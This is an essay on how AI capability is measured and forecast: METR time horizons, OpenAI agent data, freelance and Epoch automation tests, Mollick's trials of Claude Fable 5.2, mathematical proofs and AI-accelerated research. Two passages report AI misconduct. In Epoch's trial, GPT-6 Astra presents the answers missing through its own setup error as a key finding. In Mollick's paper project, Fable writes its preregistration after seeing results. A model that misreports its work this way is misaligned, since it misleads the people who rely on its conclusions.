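To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. If the model solves nearly everything, the 50% point could lie almost anywhere beyond the longest task. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, but only 31 took people eight hours or more, and the newest models failed few of those.

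METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The model was clearly better than its predecessors, but nobody could tell whether progress had sped up or the result was due to chance. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the lengths of the longest tasks are more often guessed than measured.

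The estimates also became more sensitive to choices in the analysis. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its curve-fitting had lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%, and older models' by less. In May, it added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

On 20 November 2026, METR updated the chart with much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to The Information, as cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the main result is that GPT-6 Astra and similar models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The lengths of the new tasks are estimates, so the one-week figure is less precise than the 2025 figure of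 50 minutes.

METR also gave the models tasks that a program can't score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a good evaluation is hard for people too, and a junior researcher might also have done poorly, but the result is striking for systems that can finish a week's programming.

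Training probably explains why AI models are better at coding and arithmetic than at choosing research directions. Developers can reward a model millions of times for code that passes its tests or a sum that comes out right. They can't do the same for choosing a good research direction, since it may take a year to find out whether it was good.

### METR's critics

In May 2026, Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar and that the tasks cover only software. An engineer may oversee a project for months or years, so even a 16-hour task is a small piece of the job. He is right that a high 50% horizon is of little use to someone who needs dependable work. But the people METR timed also succeeded in only 286 of their 558 attempts at tasks longer than about a minute. Most of them would presumably do much better in jobs they knew.

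In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin goes further, arguing that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. In the original study's tasks, nobody had to coordinate with anyone else, mistakes rarely had lasting consequences, and a program could always score the answer. Witkin also considers the sample of people too small and too similar to METR's own staff. *How to game the METR plot* argues that only 14 tasks determined the horizons that mattered most at the time, so passing one or two more could lengthen a model's horizon considerably. Most of the 14 were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning jobs, which developers deliberately train models to do.

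Kwa and colleagues had partly tested the complaint that the tasks were too tidy. They rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether resources were limited or the situation kept changing. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones, which is decent evidence that the trend doesn't appear only because the tasks are tidy. The evidence is weaker for work much messier than anything in METR's collection, and the November results on judgement suggest that such work is different.

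### OpenAI's researchers and their agents

The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses data on jobs that the company's researchers wanted done and gave to agents. It estimates how often the agents finished these jobs on their own.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing code for systems that serve models to users. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis, and 43% for building research infrastructure.

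These numbers are less reliable than benchmark scores. In the September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an AI system estimated how long each job would have taken a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out cases with uncertain outcomes, so if many of those were unnoticed failures, the true success rates are lower. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026), OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which jobs they hand over, so some of the improvement could come from people choosing jobs better rather than from better agents.

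The two rows of the table offer a test of a simple theory about long jobs. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that METR's results fit an agent with a constant chance of failing in each unit of time, like a radioactive atom with a constant chance of decaying. If the chance of failure per hour is r, then

P(t) = (1 − r)^t

If we treat the jobs in OpenAI's shorter group as three hours long and those in the longer group as six, the 46% success rate on the shorter jobs means that r is about 23%. Under the theory, a six-hour job is like two three-hour jobs in a row, so the agent should finish 0.46 × 0.46 ≈ 21% of them, but OpenAI observed 35%. The theory's prediction for March is also too low, at 5% compared with the 13% OpenAI observed.

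So agents do better on long jobs than the theory predicts. This may be because they notice and fix some of their mistakes, or because jobs differ in difficulty. Suppose agents always finish 32% of jobs, whatever their length, and have a 41% chance of failing in each hour of the others. They would finish 0.32 + 0.68 × 0.59³ ≈ 46% of three-hour jobs and 0.32 + 0.68 × 0.59⁶ ≈ 35% of six-hour jobs, which matches both figures. The 32% and 41% are invented, but the pattern resembles METR's finding that GPT-5 nearly always succeeds at some tasks and nearly always fails at others.

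Each group also covers a wide range of task lengths, so the averages may not be three and six hours. If they were 3.3 and 4.5 hours, a constant failure rate would predict the 35% observed for the longer group. Researchers may hand over a six-hour job only when they think the agent has a good chance. Or the longer group may include more monitoring, which takes a person hours but is mostly waiting. The figures make a constant failure rate unlikely but don't rule it out.

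A 35% success rate can still save time. If a job takes a person six hours, the agent saves her 0.35 × 6 = 2.1 hours on average, so it's worth trying if checking the result takes less time than that. At March's 13% success rate, checking would have had to take less than 47 minutes. This assumes that she catches every failure and has to redo failed jobs from scratch. In practice, she can often rescue a failed job by stepping in. In the six months covered by the September edition, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour jobs.

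OpenAI announced in that edition that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's figures don't contradict this, because interns get a lot of help, but they show that in October its researchers couldn't rely on AI to finish an ordinary afternoon's work without help.

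The researchers value the agents anyway. In an internal poll reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 said they would rather work with the latest internal model than with both a 2024 model and a mid-career engineer. When OpenAI asked who came up with the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra's pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), researchers credited people with all of them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, and one credited it with key insights. The researchers are describing an exceptionally useful assistant, and people at OpenAI still decide what to work on.

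### Ramez Naam's sixteen minutes

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam, a technology writer and former Microsoft engineer, says he thinks such data show that METR's chart badly misleads people about real work. He calculates that agents at OpenAI reach 80% success on jobs that take a person about 16 minutes, and agents at Google on jobs that take about nine. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for faulty tools and ambiguous or impossible requests. He also estimates METR-style horizons for current models from their scores on a general index of AI ability. Those estimates are 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than the Google one. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts.

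Much of the gap in length arises because METR and OpenAI base their times on different people. METR times people who are new to the project, whereas OpenAI estimates the time for work on its own systems, which its staff already know. When Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's programming jobs to outside contractors, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. By that ratio, a job that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes might take one of METR's contractors between 80 minutes and nearly five hours. That would shrink Naam's 33-fold gap to between about two-fold and seven-fold. The ratio comes from only a few jobs, so this is a rough correction. Naam acknowledges the effect and puts it at up to ten-fold, which he considers too small to explain the gap.

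Messiness could explain much of the rest. METR warns in its FAQ that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do eight hours of a professional's work, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it. Naam's evidence therefore conflicts more with a common reading of the chart than with what METR claims.

Naam's claim about slow growth is harder to answer. As a rough check, one can fit a METR-style curve to the two OpenAI figures for each month, again treating the jobs as three and six hours long. The 50% horizon rises from about 54 minutes in March to 2 hours 20 minutes in October, doubling every five months, but the 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 17. Two points are very few for fitting a curve, and 17 minutes is far outside the range they cover, but the result is close to Naam's. In OpenAI's data, agents became much better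 at long jobs but not much more dependable at short ones.

Some of the failures on short jobs may be due to the requests rather than the agents. If 15% of requests were impossible or too vague for anyone to complete, an agent would need to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam's adjustment allows for such requests, and he says the uncertainty doesn't change his conclusions much. OpenAI could settle the question by giving human engineers a sample of the same requests, without letting them ask questions, and counting how many they finish.

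### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, introduced in October 2025 by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including product design, animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. The typical project took a freelancer about 11 hours and cost about $200, and some took more than 100 hours. The agent gets the client's instructions and files. Evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

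The best agent in October 2025 had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. GPT-5's rate was 1.7%. In 45.6% of the projects, the evaluators found the quality too poor for professional work, for example when an agent built an illustration from a few basic shapes. In 35.7%, the work was incomplete or malformed. Sometimes parts of a project didn't match, such as when several views of what should have been one house showed different houses. The agents succeeded mostly at audio editing, simple images, written reports and charts.

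By mid-2026 the best rate had risen to 16.1%, more than six times what it had been less than a year earlier. A client who gave every project to the best agent would still have had to reject about five out of six. The 16.1% figure predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

The index is harder for current models than METR's tests because many of its projects require looking at a drawing, listening to a recording or using specialist design software, while METR's original tasks needed only text. A low automation rate can therefore reflect poor vision and trouble handling files as much as an inability to work for eleven hours. Either weakness still leaves the client without usable work.

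### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own staff

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models work that Epoch AI's employees do regularly, including data analysis, graphic design and planning research projects. They judged the results by the standards they apply to employees. Each job had a list of requirements, and Epoch could safely automate the job if a model met all of them. In October 2026 the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision on every job.

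The requirements a model meets are often the easier ones, so meeting 65% of them doesn't mean AI can do 65% of the work. For example, models came up with promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

One bad decision can also make the rest of the work worthless. In a pilot experiment, Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what those models could do. The work could still earn points if the code ran and the write-up was clear. But a report that is 65% right and wrong about its main result is worse than no report, because it misleads anyone who relies on its conclusion.

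Anyone repairing the work has to find its faults first, and nothing marks which 35% is missing. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's house style and still produced a graphic with too much information to read easily. A designer would notice that immediately, but an expert could need an hour to find the flaw in Astra's experiment, and would find it only if they suspected a problem.

In one respect, this test understates how much Epoch can automate. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making job from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing jobs that models can do, the average for the remaining jobs could stay low while AI takes over more of the work.

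The newer models in Hong's November trial also fell short, though they included the two highest scorers on Epoch's general index of AI ability. Epoch is only one employer and does unusual work, but its staff know what they want from each job, so they can judge the results better than outside graders with a checklist.

### Ethan Mollick's trials of Claude Fable 5.2

Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, tried Fable 5.2 before its release in November 2026 and described the results in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. He chose the projects and judged most of them himself, so the trials are closer to a product review than an experiment. They are still useful because he gave the model very large assignments and reported the flaws in the results.

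He asked whether Fable was as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, and answered "almost". He called its ability "jagged", meaning uneven, but its weak spots were harder to describe because they were no longer simple errors or invented facts.

Fable did best at programming. Mollick asked it to make a games console out of a small USB keyboard with a few light-up keys, a knob and a joystick. He knew of no public instructions for this. Fable worked out how to change the lights and detect turns of the knob by studying the code of two apps that work with the keyboard. It then wrote six playable games, all on the first attempt.

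Mollick asked Fable for a business that would make him at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment salespeople which parks and water projects cities were planning, before the cities invited bids. It read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed to get such a plan from a team of MBA students at the end of a semester. Fable put the chance of success at 20–40%. Mollick stopped before the launch because he worried that the business would take customers' money without giving them enough in return, and some of the systems it depended on didn't exist yet. The trial shows that Fable can plan a business, but it didn't test whether Fable can run one.

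Fable also rebuilt, as a website, a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, with a piece on each of 35 major works. Neither Mollick nor the other AI systems that checked the site found major errors. But the first version was joyless, and the second, made after Mollick complained, was childish, with bells for visitors to ring. Fable also explained the rhythm of poems confidently without considering what Auden had written about them. It fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but found none of them itself.

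Mollick wasn't sure whether the problem was Fable, his own vague request or a difference in taste. A human web designer might also have started with something dull, but would probably have shown him a sketch before building pages for 35 works. An agent that finishes the whole site before anyone sees it has less reason to stop for feedback.

In the last of these projects, Fable had to find an open question in entrepreneurship research and write a paper on it. Fable found that registrations of new companies rose about 17% when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1, and fell about 17% when the United Kingdom raised its fee from £12 to £50. Later records didn't show matching changes in business activity, which suggests that many of the extra companies did very little. Mollick thought the work was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students.

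Mollick had also asked Fable to preregister the study, which means publicly recording the hypothesis and methods before seeing the results, so that nobody can change them afterwards to fit. But Fable kept its plans inside the project and wrote some of them after seeing earlier results. It also answered every criticism from its reviewing agents with a new analysis and never cut anything, so the paper grew to 182 pages. Mollick had spent less than an hour on it, and nobody had fully checked the results.

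## Will the remaining gaps close within a few years?

A model that writes a 182-page paper without cutting a line might learn to edit next year, or might still be unable to in 2035. People who expect the gaps to last usually argue that present methods lack some essential ingredient, while those who expect them to close soon extrapolate from past trends or argue that AI will speed up its own development.

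### Is an ingredient missing?

The argument that something is missing runs roughly like this:

1. A human-level agent needs a particular ability.
2. Training neural networks with more data and computing power won't produce that ability.
3. Nobody will find another way to supply it within a few years.

So AI will not become a human-level agent by about 2030. Gary Marcus, Yann LeCun and François Chollet have each named a different ability.

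For Marcus it is the exact handling of explicit symbols, such as rules, variables and stored facts. A spreadsheet adds up a column correctly even if the numbers are unusual, whereas a neural network computes what is likely, so it can make things up. In an interview published on 7 November 2026 and summarised in Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), he said that companies had been adding ordinary code around their models since late 2023 and didn't want to admit it. He has a point. When Anthropic accidentally published the code of its programming assistant, Claude Code, in March, the harness around the model ran to more than 500,000 lines.

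But if the harness supplies the symbols that Marcus says are missing, his theory gives less reason to expect the gaps to last. He could reasonably reply that harnesses mostly manage permissions, tools and memory, and hold no dependable facts about the world. That reply makes his theory harder to test, though, because he could credit almost any success to symbols and blame almost any failure on having too few of them.

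LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks the missing ability is a world model, an internal simulation that predicts the effects of actions. He expects machines to learn one mainly by watching the world, as infants do. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that builds such systems. He has also argued that language models are bound to fail at long answers. If each fragment of text has a chance e of going wrong, an answer of n fragments is right with probability (1 − e)^n. When e is one in a thousand, that probability is 37% for 1,000 fragments and about one in 22,000 for 10,000. Models now regularly produce correct solutions longer than 10,000 fragments. Like Toby Ord's constant failure rate for long jobs, the formula leaves out mistakes that a model notices and fixes.

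Chollet argued that AI lacked the ability to adapt to situations nobody had planned for. His essay *AI is cognitive automation, not cognitive autonomy*, from about 2022, compared AI to a cartoon, which can be very realistic but only plays the scenes someone drew. He thought AI that sets its own goals and handles unforeseen situations would remain science fiction for the foreseeable future. When OpenAI's o3 did well on his puzzles in December 2024, he acknowledged that it could adapt to new tasks, which earlier GPT models could not do in the same way.

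Several of their predictions are specific enough to check.

| Prediction | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Marcus, 2022: deep learning is "hitting a wall" | Models improved enormously; Marcus credits the added programming |
| Marcus, 2024: methods that rely on checking will help mathematics more than other fields | Correct so far |
| LeCun, 2022: no model trained on text, not even a "GPT-5000", will learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table | Wrong within about a year |
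| LeCun, January 2025: in three to five years, nobody sensible will make a language model the centre of an AI system | Open until 2028–2030; the leading agents still do |
| Chollet, about 2022: AI can't adapt to situations its designers didn't plan for | Hard to square with near-perfect scores on unfamiliar games |

The least accurate predictions have been those about what language models could never do. In Apple's experiment, a general model commanding a robot arm beat a specialist that had learned to predict how scenes change, which also weakens LeCun's view of the physical world. LeCun could fairly answer that the general model trains on images as well as text, and that conventional software planned the arm's path.

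The third premise gets much less attention than the other two, although the date depends on it. LeCun and Chollet both run organisations that are trying to build what they say is missing. Several large companies are researching learning on the job, which Dwarkesh Patel says is missing. The fact that AI lacks an ability in 2026 is not in itself a reason to think it will still lack it in 2030. The history of AI gives some reason to think so, since earlier missing pieces took decades to find, but far fewer people were looking for them and they had far less computing power.

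### Two mathematical results

Research mathematics was the most surprising success of 2026, and people draw opposite lessons from it.

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function. For numbers s greater than 1, this function is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of ½. If this is true, the number of primes below x never differs from a standard estimate by much more than √x.

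On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. A checker can accept a valid proof of the wrong statement, so Lean's users also had to confirm that Alpöge had proved what he claimed. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they did this. Experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that its theorem matched the vetted statement, and several independently written checkers checked the proof. The communities certified it as correct a day after its release.

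In a note quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge thought of combining two techniques that already worked in a simplified setting, and he steered Claude towards the corresponding situation in the full problem. He writes that Claude then "far outpaced" him and made dozens of suggestions that astonished him.

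OpenAI's work on matrix multiplication involved less visible human guidance. The school method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices, or tables of numbers, takes about n³ steps, so doubling n multiplies the work by eight. In October the company released an AI-generated proof that n^2.25 steps are essentially enough, so doubling n multiplies the work by only about 4.8. Outsiders quickly worked through it. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) replaced OpenAI's indirect argument with an explicit construction of the method. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) explained the result and showed that it holds over every field, the general kind of number system used here. On 24 November OpenAI added a proof, partly checked by computer, that no method can do better. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI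 Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that, if this proof holds, researchers were wrong to conjecture that the work for large matrices can grow barely faster than the number of entries.

Before these results, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus had warned in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* against reading too much into solved mathematical problems. They argued that general intelligence means flexible competence across many environments, which success on particular problems doesn't establish. They are right about that, but two years earlier hardly any sceptic would have said that language models could write original proofs.

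### From proofs to paid work

Two days after the Riemann proof, Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called it "truly, genuinely amazing" but didn't expect the success to carry over to other fields. He explained that Alpöge had guided the work for months, and that Alpöge and Claude had relied on Lean and on Mathlib, more than two million lines of formal mathematics that many people had spent years writing. Biology and business, he argued, have no comparable tools or libraries, and a contract negotiation, for example, can't be formally verified.

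Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for decades, drew a more alarming conclusion in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. He thinks the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including building better AI. Yudkowsky and Marcus disagree about nearly everything else, but both expect rapid progress where a test can show whether the work is right.

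A test is useful after training as well as during it, because people can use it to discard failures. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of results, and that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. If each family answers one problem, the model produced results for about one problem in eleven. That rate would please a mathematician, but the same rate of correct tax returns would not satisfy an accountant's client who couldn't tell which returns were correct.

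Even in mathematics, models cannot yet reliably judge prose arguments without a formal checker. About half the manuscripts in OpenAI's release were unverified when it published them, and within days the company withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. Liu and his collaborators, who build a checking agent called OSVerify, ran it on eleven of the preprints, and in each one it found mistakes that OpenAI's own model had overlooked. They have an interest in making their agent look good, and a mistake in a proof isn't always fatal. But in another paper, on number theory, OSVerify found an error after three leading models had found nothing wrong in 12 rounds of review.

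Nobody could test the explanation of the Riemann proof. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University complained that the proof doesn't answer the question "why?" The same project produced a certified proof and a hopeless explanation of it, as the argument about testing predicts.

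Some untestable work does become testable, though. Choosing what to try next in a research project takes judgement, but people can often tell which choice was better once the project is over. Anthropic compared Claude's choices with those of its researchers at difficult points in real sessions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Anthropic was measuring its own product, and a single next step is much easier to judge than a year's research plan. Still, the result suggests that some kinds of judgement improve along with AI's other abilities.

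Much office work is harder to check than a Lean proof but easier to check than a poem. An invoice is right or wrong, for example, but checking it requires knowing what the client agreed to. Developers can build tests for a good deal of this work by paying specialists to write requirements, as OpenAI did for everyday errands. They can't do so cheaply for each employer's unwritten preferences, and the mathematical results are very little help in predicting how AI will do on work that depends on those preferences.

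### Extending the trend

Another argument avoids theories about ingredients and simply continues a line:

1. The length of task that leading models can finish has doubled every few months for years.
2. It will keep doubling for several more years.
3. An agent that can finish long enough tasks of this kind can do a whole job.

Human-level agents should arrive before about 2030. If AI's 50% time horizon is a 40-hour week in September 2026, it needs about five and a half doublings to reach a working year of 1,800 hours. If it doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's latest figures suggest, it would reach a year in spring 2028. At the older pace of seven months, it would do so in late 2029.

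The forecast depends far more on the choice of measure than on which of those two rates is used. OpenAI's records of its own agents imply, very roughly, that the length of job they finish 80% of the time rose from 13 to 17 minutes between March and October. At that pace, it would double every 18 months and take nearly eleven years to reach a working week. Neither trend is a dependable guide that far out, but the slower one comes closer to measuring the reliability that an unsupervised agent needs.

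The trend could also end because of limited resources. Global AI computing capacity has been doubling every seven months, according to Epoch AI data listed with 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*. Chips, power stations and money can't keep growing at that rate for long, because within a decade it would multiply today's capacity by more than 100,000. In an October 2025 lecture reported in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, Marcus pointed out that the rules linking computing power to performance are only observations, like Moore's law about the number of transistors on a chip. But Moore's law held for about half a century after people noticed it, and the second premise requires the current trend to last only about three more years.

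### Lewis on units

Gregory Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*, arguing that there is no scale for AI progress on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree does on a thermometer. We need such a scale to say that AI is improving exponentially or slowing down.

Ranking people by ability is easy enough. If one person scores six out of ten in a maths test and another scores four, the first is probably better at maths, but it would be silly to call them 50% better. Lewis also gives the example of Zinedine Zidane, who was better than an average professional footballer, who is better than a child in the playground. Nobody can measure how many times larger one gap is than the other. Running speed does have units, but Zidane didn't run ten times faster than his opponents.

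A model's time horizon needn't be proportional to its ability, even though hours are equal units. METR estimates the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and that of Opus 4.6 at about twelve. If ability were proportional to hours, the step between these two models, released three months apart, would exceed all progress in AI up to Opus 4.5, and hardly anyone who used both would agree that it does.

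Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has a different weakness. In simplified form, it assumes that

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, α_b is how sharply the benchmark separates models, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. On the standard curve with α_b set to 1, a model that scores 88% is two units above the benchmark and one that scores 27% is one unit below, so the gap between them is three units. Those units come from the shape of the curve. Epoch chose a conventional shape, but another could fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently. Benchmark designers also keep writing tests that suit the current models, so the ruler changes along with the thing it measures.

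The index has risen in nearly a straight line, while time horizons have shot upwards. Lewis says these are essentially the same trend plotted on different vertical axes, and that neither shows how fast capability is really growing.

Defenders of the trend argument can answer Lewis on test scores without a perfect scale, because they can predict the date on which an agent will pass a particular test, and that date is a matter of fact whatever the units are. But to predict when an agent could replace an accountant, they also have to say which score is enough, and nobody has shown that a one-year time horizon, or any other number, marks that point. Lewis's objection applies more strongly to casual statements of distance, such as Greg Brockman's remark in spring 2026 that he was "70 to 80% there" on AGI. That percentage would mean something only if progress had both equal units and a known endpoint.

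### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI does more and more of the research that improves AI, past trends could understate what is coming. The argument needs four premises:

1. AI already makes AI research faster.
2. Better AI will make it faster still.
3. This gain will outweigh the growing difficulty of new discoveries and the limited supply of computing power.
4. The research will close the gaps that matter for ordinary work, as well as raise test scores.

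Four statements from autumn 2026 bear on the first premise, and they seem to conflict. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. METR concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In October, Decrypt reported that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own progress. But in late November, The News International quoted DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, as saying that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

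Some of the disagreement goes away once we separate who leads the work from how fast it gets done. If the 26% of work that Claude led took people no time and everything else took as long as before, Anthropic would need 74% of the time it used to, making it 1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. So Claude leading 26% of the work isn't enough to double Anthropic's speed. Most of the extra speed would have to come from AI helping with work that people still lead, which METR's interviews at Anthropic also suggest. The 26% comes from ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may overstate how much Claude led.

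METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough of the four. METR spent eleven weeks with internal data, including unreleased models' scores, and interviewed staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the main figures. METR's best guess is that models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, again with great uncertainty, and is confident that faster growth in computing power for training didn't cause the acceleration.

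Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the causes could give other developers a roadmap. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and noted its finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

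Lewis's objection applies here because METR's calculation relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. "Twice as fast" holds only if a point gained in 2026 is worth the same as a point gained in 2024. METR acknowledges that the index favours tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement, and that growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Google DeepMind's finding of steady progress also rests on an internal index, and the laboratory said that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The two companies may have progressed at different speeds, or their indexes may measure progress differently. Kavukcuoglu gave no figure, so his remark doesn't settle which explanation is right. He may only have meant that AI helps a lot, which is consistent with the October report.

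Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration had been obvious, and that he was surprised METR's result surprised so many people. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one. He grants that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace hadn't changed apart from one jump, though he always doubted it. He notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

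### Would the speed-up feed on itself?

A one-off doubling would bring the models expected in 2030 forward by a couple of years and then have no further effect. The argument for a more dramatic effect depends on the second and third premises.

In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported being about 12 times as productive with the best internal model as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, but the figure helps illustrate how a large gain for individuals can become a much smaller one for a company. If AI makes people 12 times as fast at 55% of the work and no faster at the rest, which might include waiting for experiments to run, the company becomes 1 ÷ (0.45 + 0.55 ÷ 12) ≈ 2 times as fast. Even if AI became infinitely fast at that 55%, the company would be only 2.2 times as fast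 as without AI. Any further speedup would require AI to take over parts of the other 45%.

Whether AI progress accelerates also depends on whether AI speeds up research by more than research gets harder. As an invented example, suppose doubling AI's research ability takes 12 months, and each further doubling is 1.5 times as hard as the last. If each doubling also makes research twice as fast, the next one takes 12 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 9 months, the one after that takes 6.75, and progress keeps accelerating. If each doubling makes research only 1.2 times as fast, the next two take 15 and almost 19 months, so progress slows even though AI keeps improving. Nobody has measured the real numbers well enough to say which case we are in, and a shortage of computing power for experiments could turn the first case into the second.

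METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. But it isn't confident in that conclusion, and says its understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. OpenAI reports strong progress towards its own target of an AI researcher by March 2028.

The fourth premise matters most for ordinary jobs. Faster research would help close gaps where researchers can score progress. Continual learning is a good candidate, since an experiment can measure what a model remembers and forgets. It is much less clear how a thousand automated researchers would learn what a particular boss considers a finished report when nobody can score their attempts. They might find a general method of learning from sparse feedback, which would close this gap too. So the self-acceleration argument is a serious reason to distrust any forecast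 that the gaps will last until 2030, but it doesn't show that they will close by then.

### What forecasters have said

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. They asked some respondents when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and others when machines could do the same for every occupation. The median answers were 69 years apart, even though a machine that is better at every task should also be better at every occupation. The researchers' answers therefore did not reflect a settled view about dates.

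In results published in November 2025, a Forecasting Research Institute panel of several hundred AI experts, economists and others estimated how likely AI in 2030 was to most resemble each of three scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform much, which is close to the forecast that AI will remain an expert tool. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and outcompetes any human software engineer.

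Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has a question about when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". To count, a single system has to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, score highly on tests of knowledge and programming, and assemble a complicated model car from its instructions. An agent that could do every office job would therefore not count if it couldn't assemble the car.

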